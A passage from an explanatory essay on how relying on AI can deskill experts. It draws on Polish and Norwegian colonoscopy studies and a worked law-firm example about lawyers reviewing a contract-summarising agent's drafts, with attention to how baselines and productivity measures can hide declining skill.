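The study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long endoscopists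 spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the software.

A later trial found no lasting drop in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9%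 to 39.5% with the software. Their rate was 36.3% after the software was removed, but it was almost unchanged from the start once the analysis adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did few procedures in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they tested endoscopists after the software was removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore be temporary. The trials also used different software and counted different growths. But a firm that uses its agent every day is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. If the agent fails, the lawyers have to take over that same day, not after months of working without it.

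### Why an expert's measured value goes out of date

The Polish figures also show how the choice of baseline can change the apparent value of AI. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the software. That is about 3 points more than they found without it in the same period, but about 3 points less than they found unassisted before it was introduced. Both differences could be due to chance. But if experts get worse at working alone, an expert-alone arm will make the combination look better than it is. In the contract example, if lawyers' unaided success rate fell from 95% to 88% and full review stayed at 90%, full review would count as synergy even though its summaries had not improved.

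An expert's apparent productivity can rise while her skill falls. Under full review, lawyers catch 200 of the agent's 300 errors in 6,000 minutes, or one every 30 minutes. Suppose their catch rate falls by a tenth each year for three years, and their time on each summary drops from 6 minutes to 4. They would then catch about 146 errors in 4,000 minutes, or one every 27 minutes. They would appear more productive, but 154 wrong summaries would get through instead of 100.

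A firm will notice this only if it tracks the catch rate and the escaped errors as well as the minutes, and regularly tests its experts without the agent. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes lost skill as the most visible of the harms it considers, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Lost skill is visible in this way only if someone still gives those assessments without AI. The tests should be equally hard each year, since the contracts that reach the lawyers will change as the agent improves.

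Having experts do some work unaided can test whether their skills have declined. If lawyers wrote one summary in 20 from scratch instead of reviewing the agent's draft, 1,000 contracts would take 1,700 more minutes, or 28% more than full review alone. The unaided work would keep the lawyers in practice and give the firm a small expert-alone arm every year. Fifty summaries are too few to reveal a small decline, so the firm would have to combine several batches to detect one.

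Results for newer staff need to be reported separately. Most of today's experts learned their work before agents could do it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who start out with agents may never develop the skills needed to judge them. A department-wide average could stay high for years because of the older lawyers, then fall quickly as they retire.
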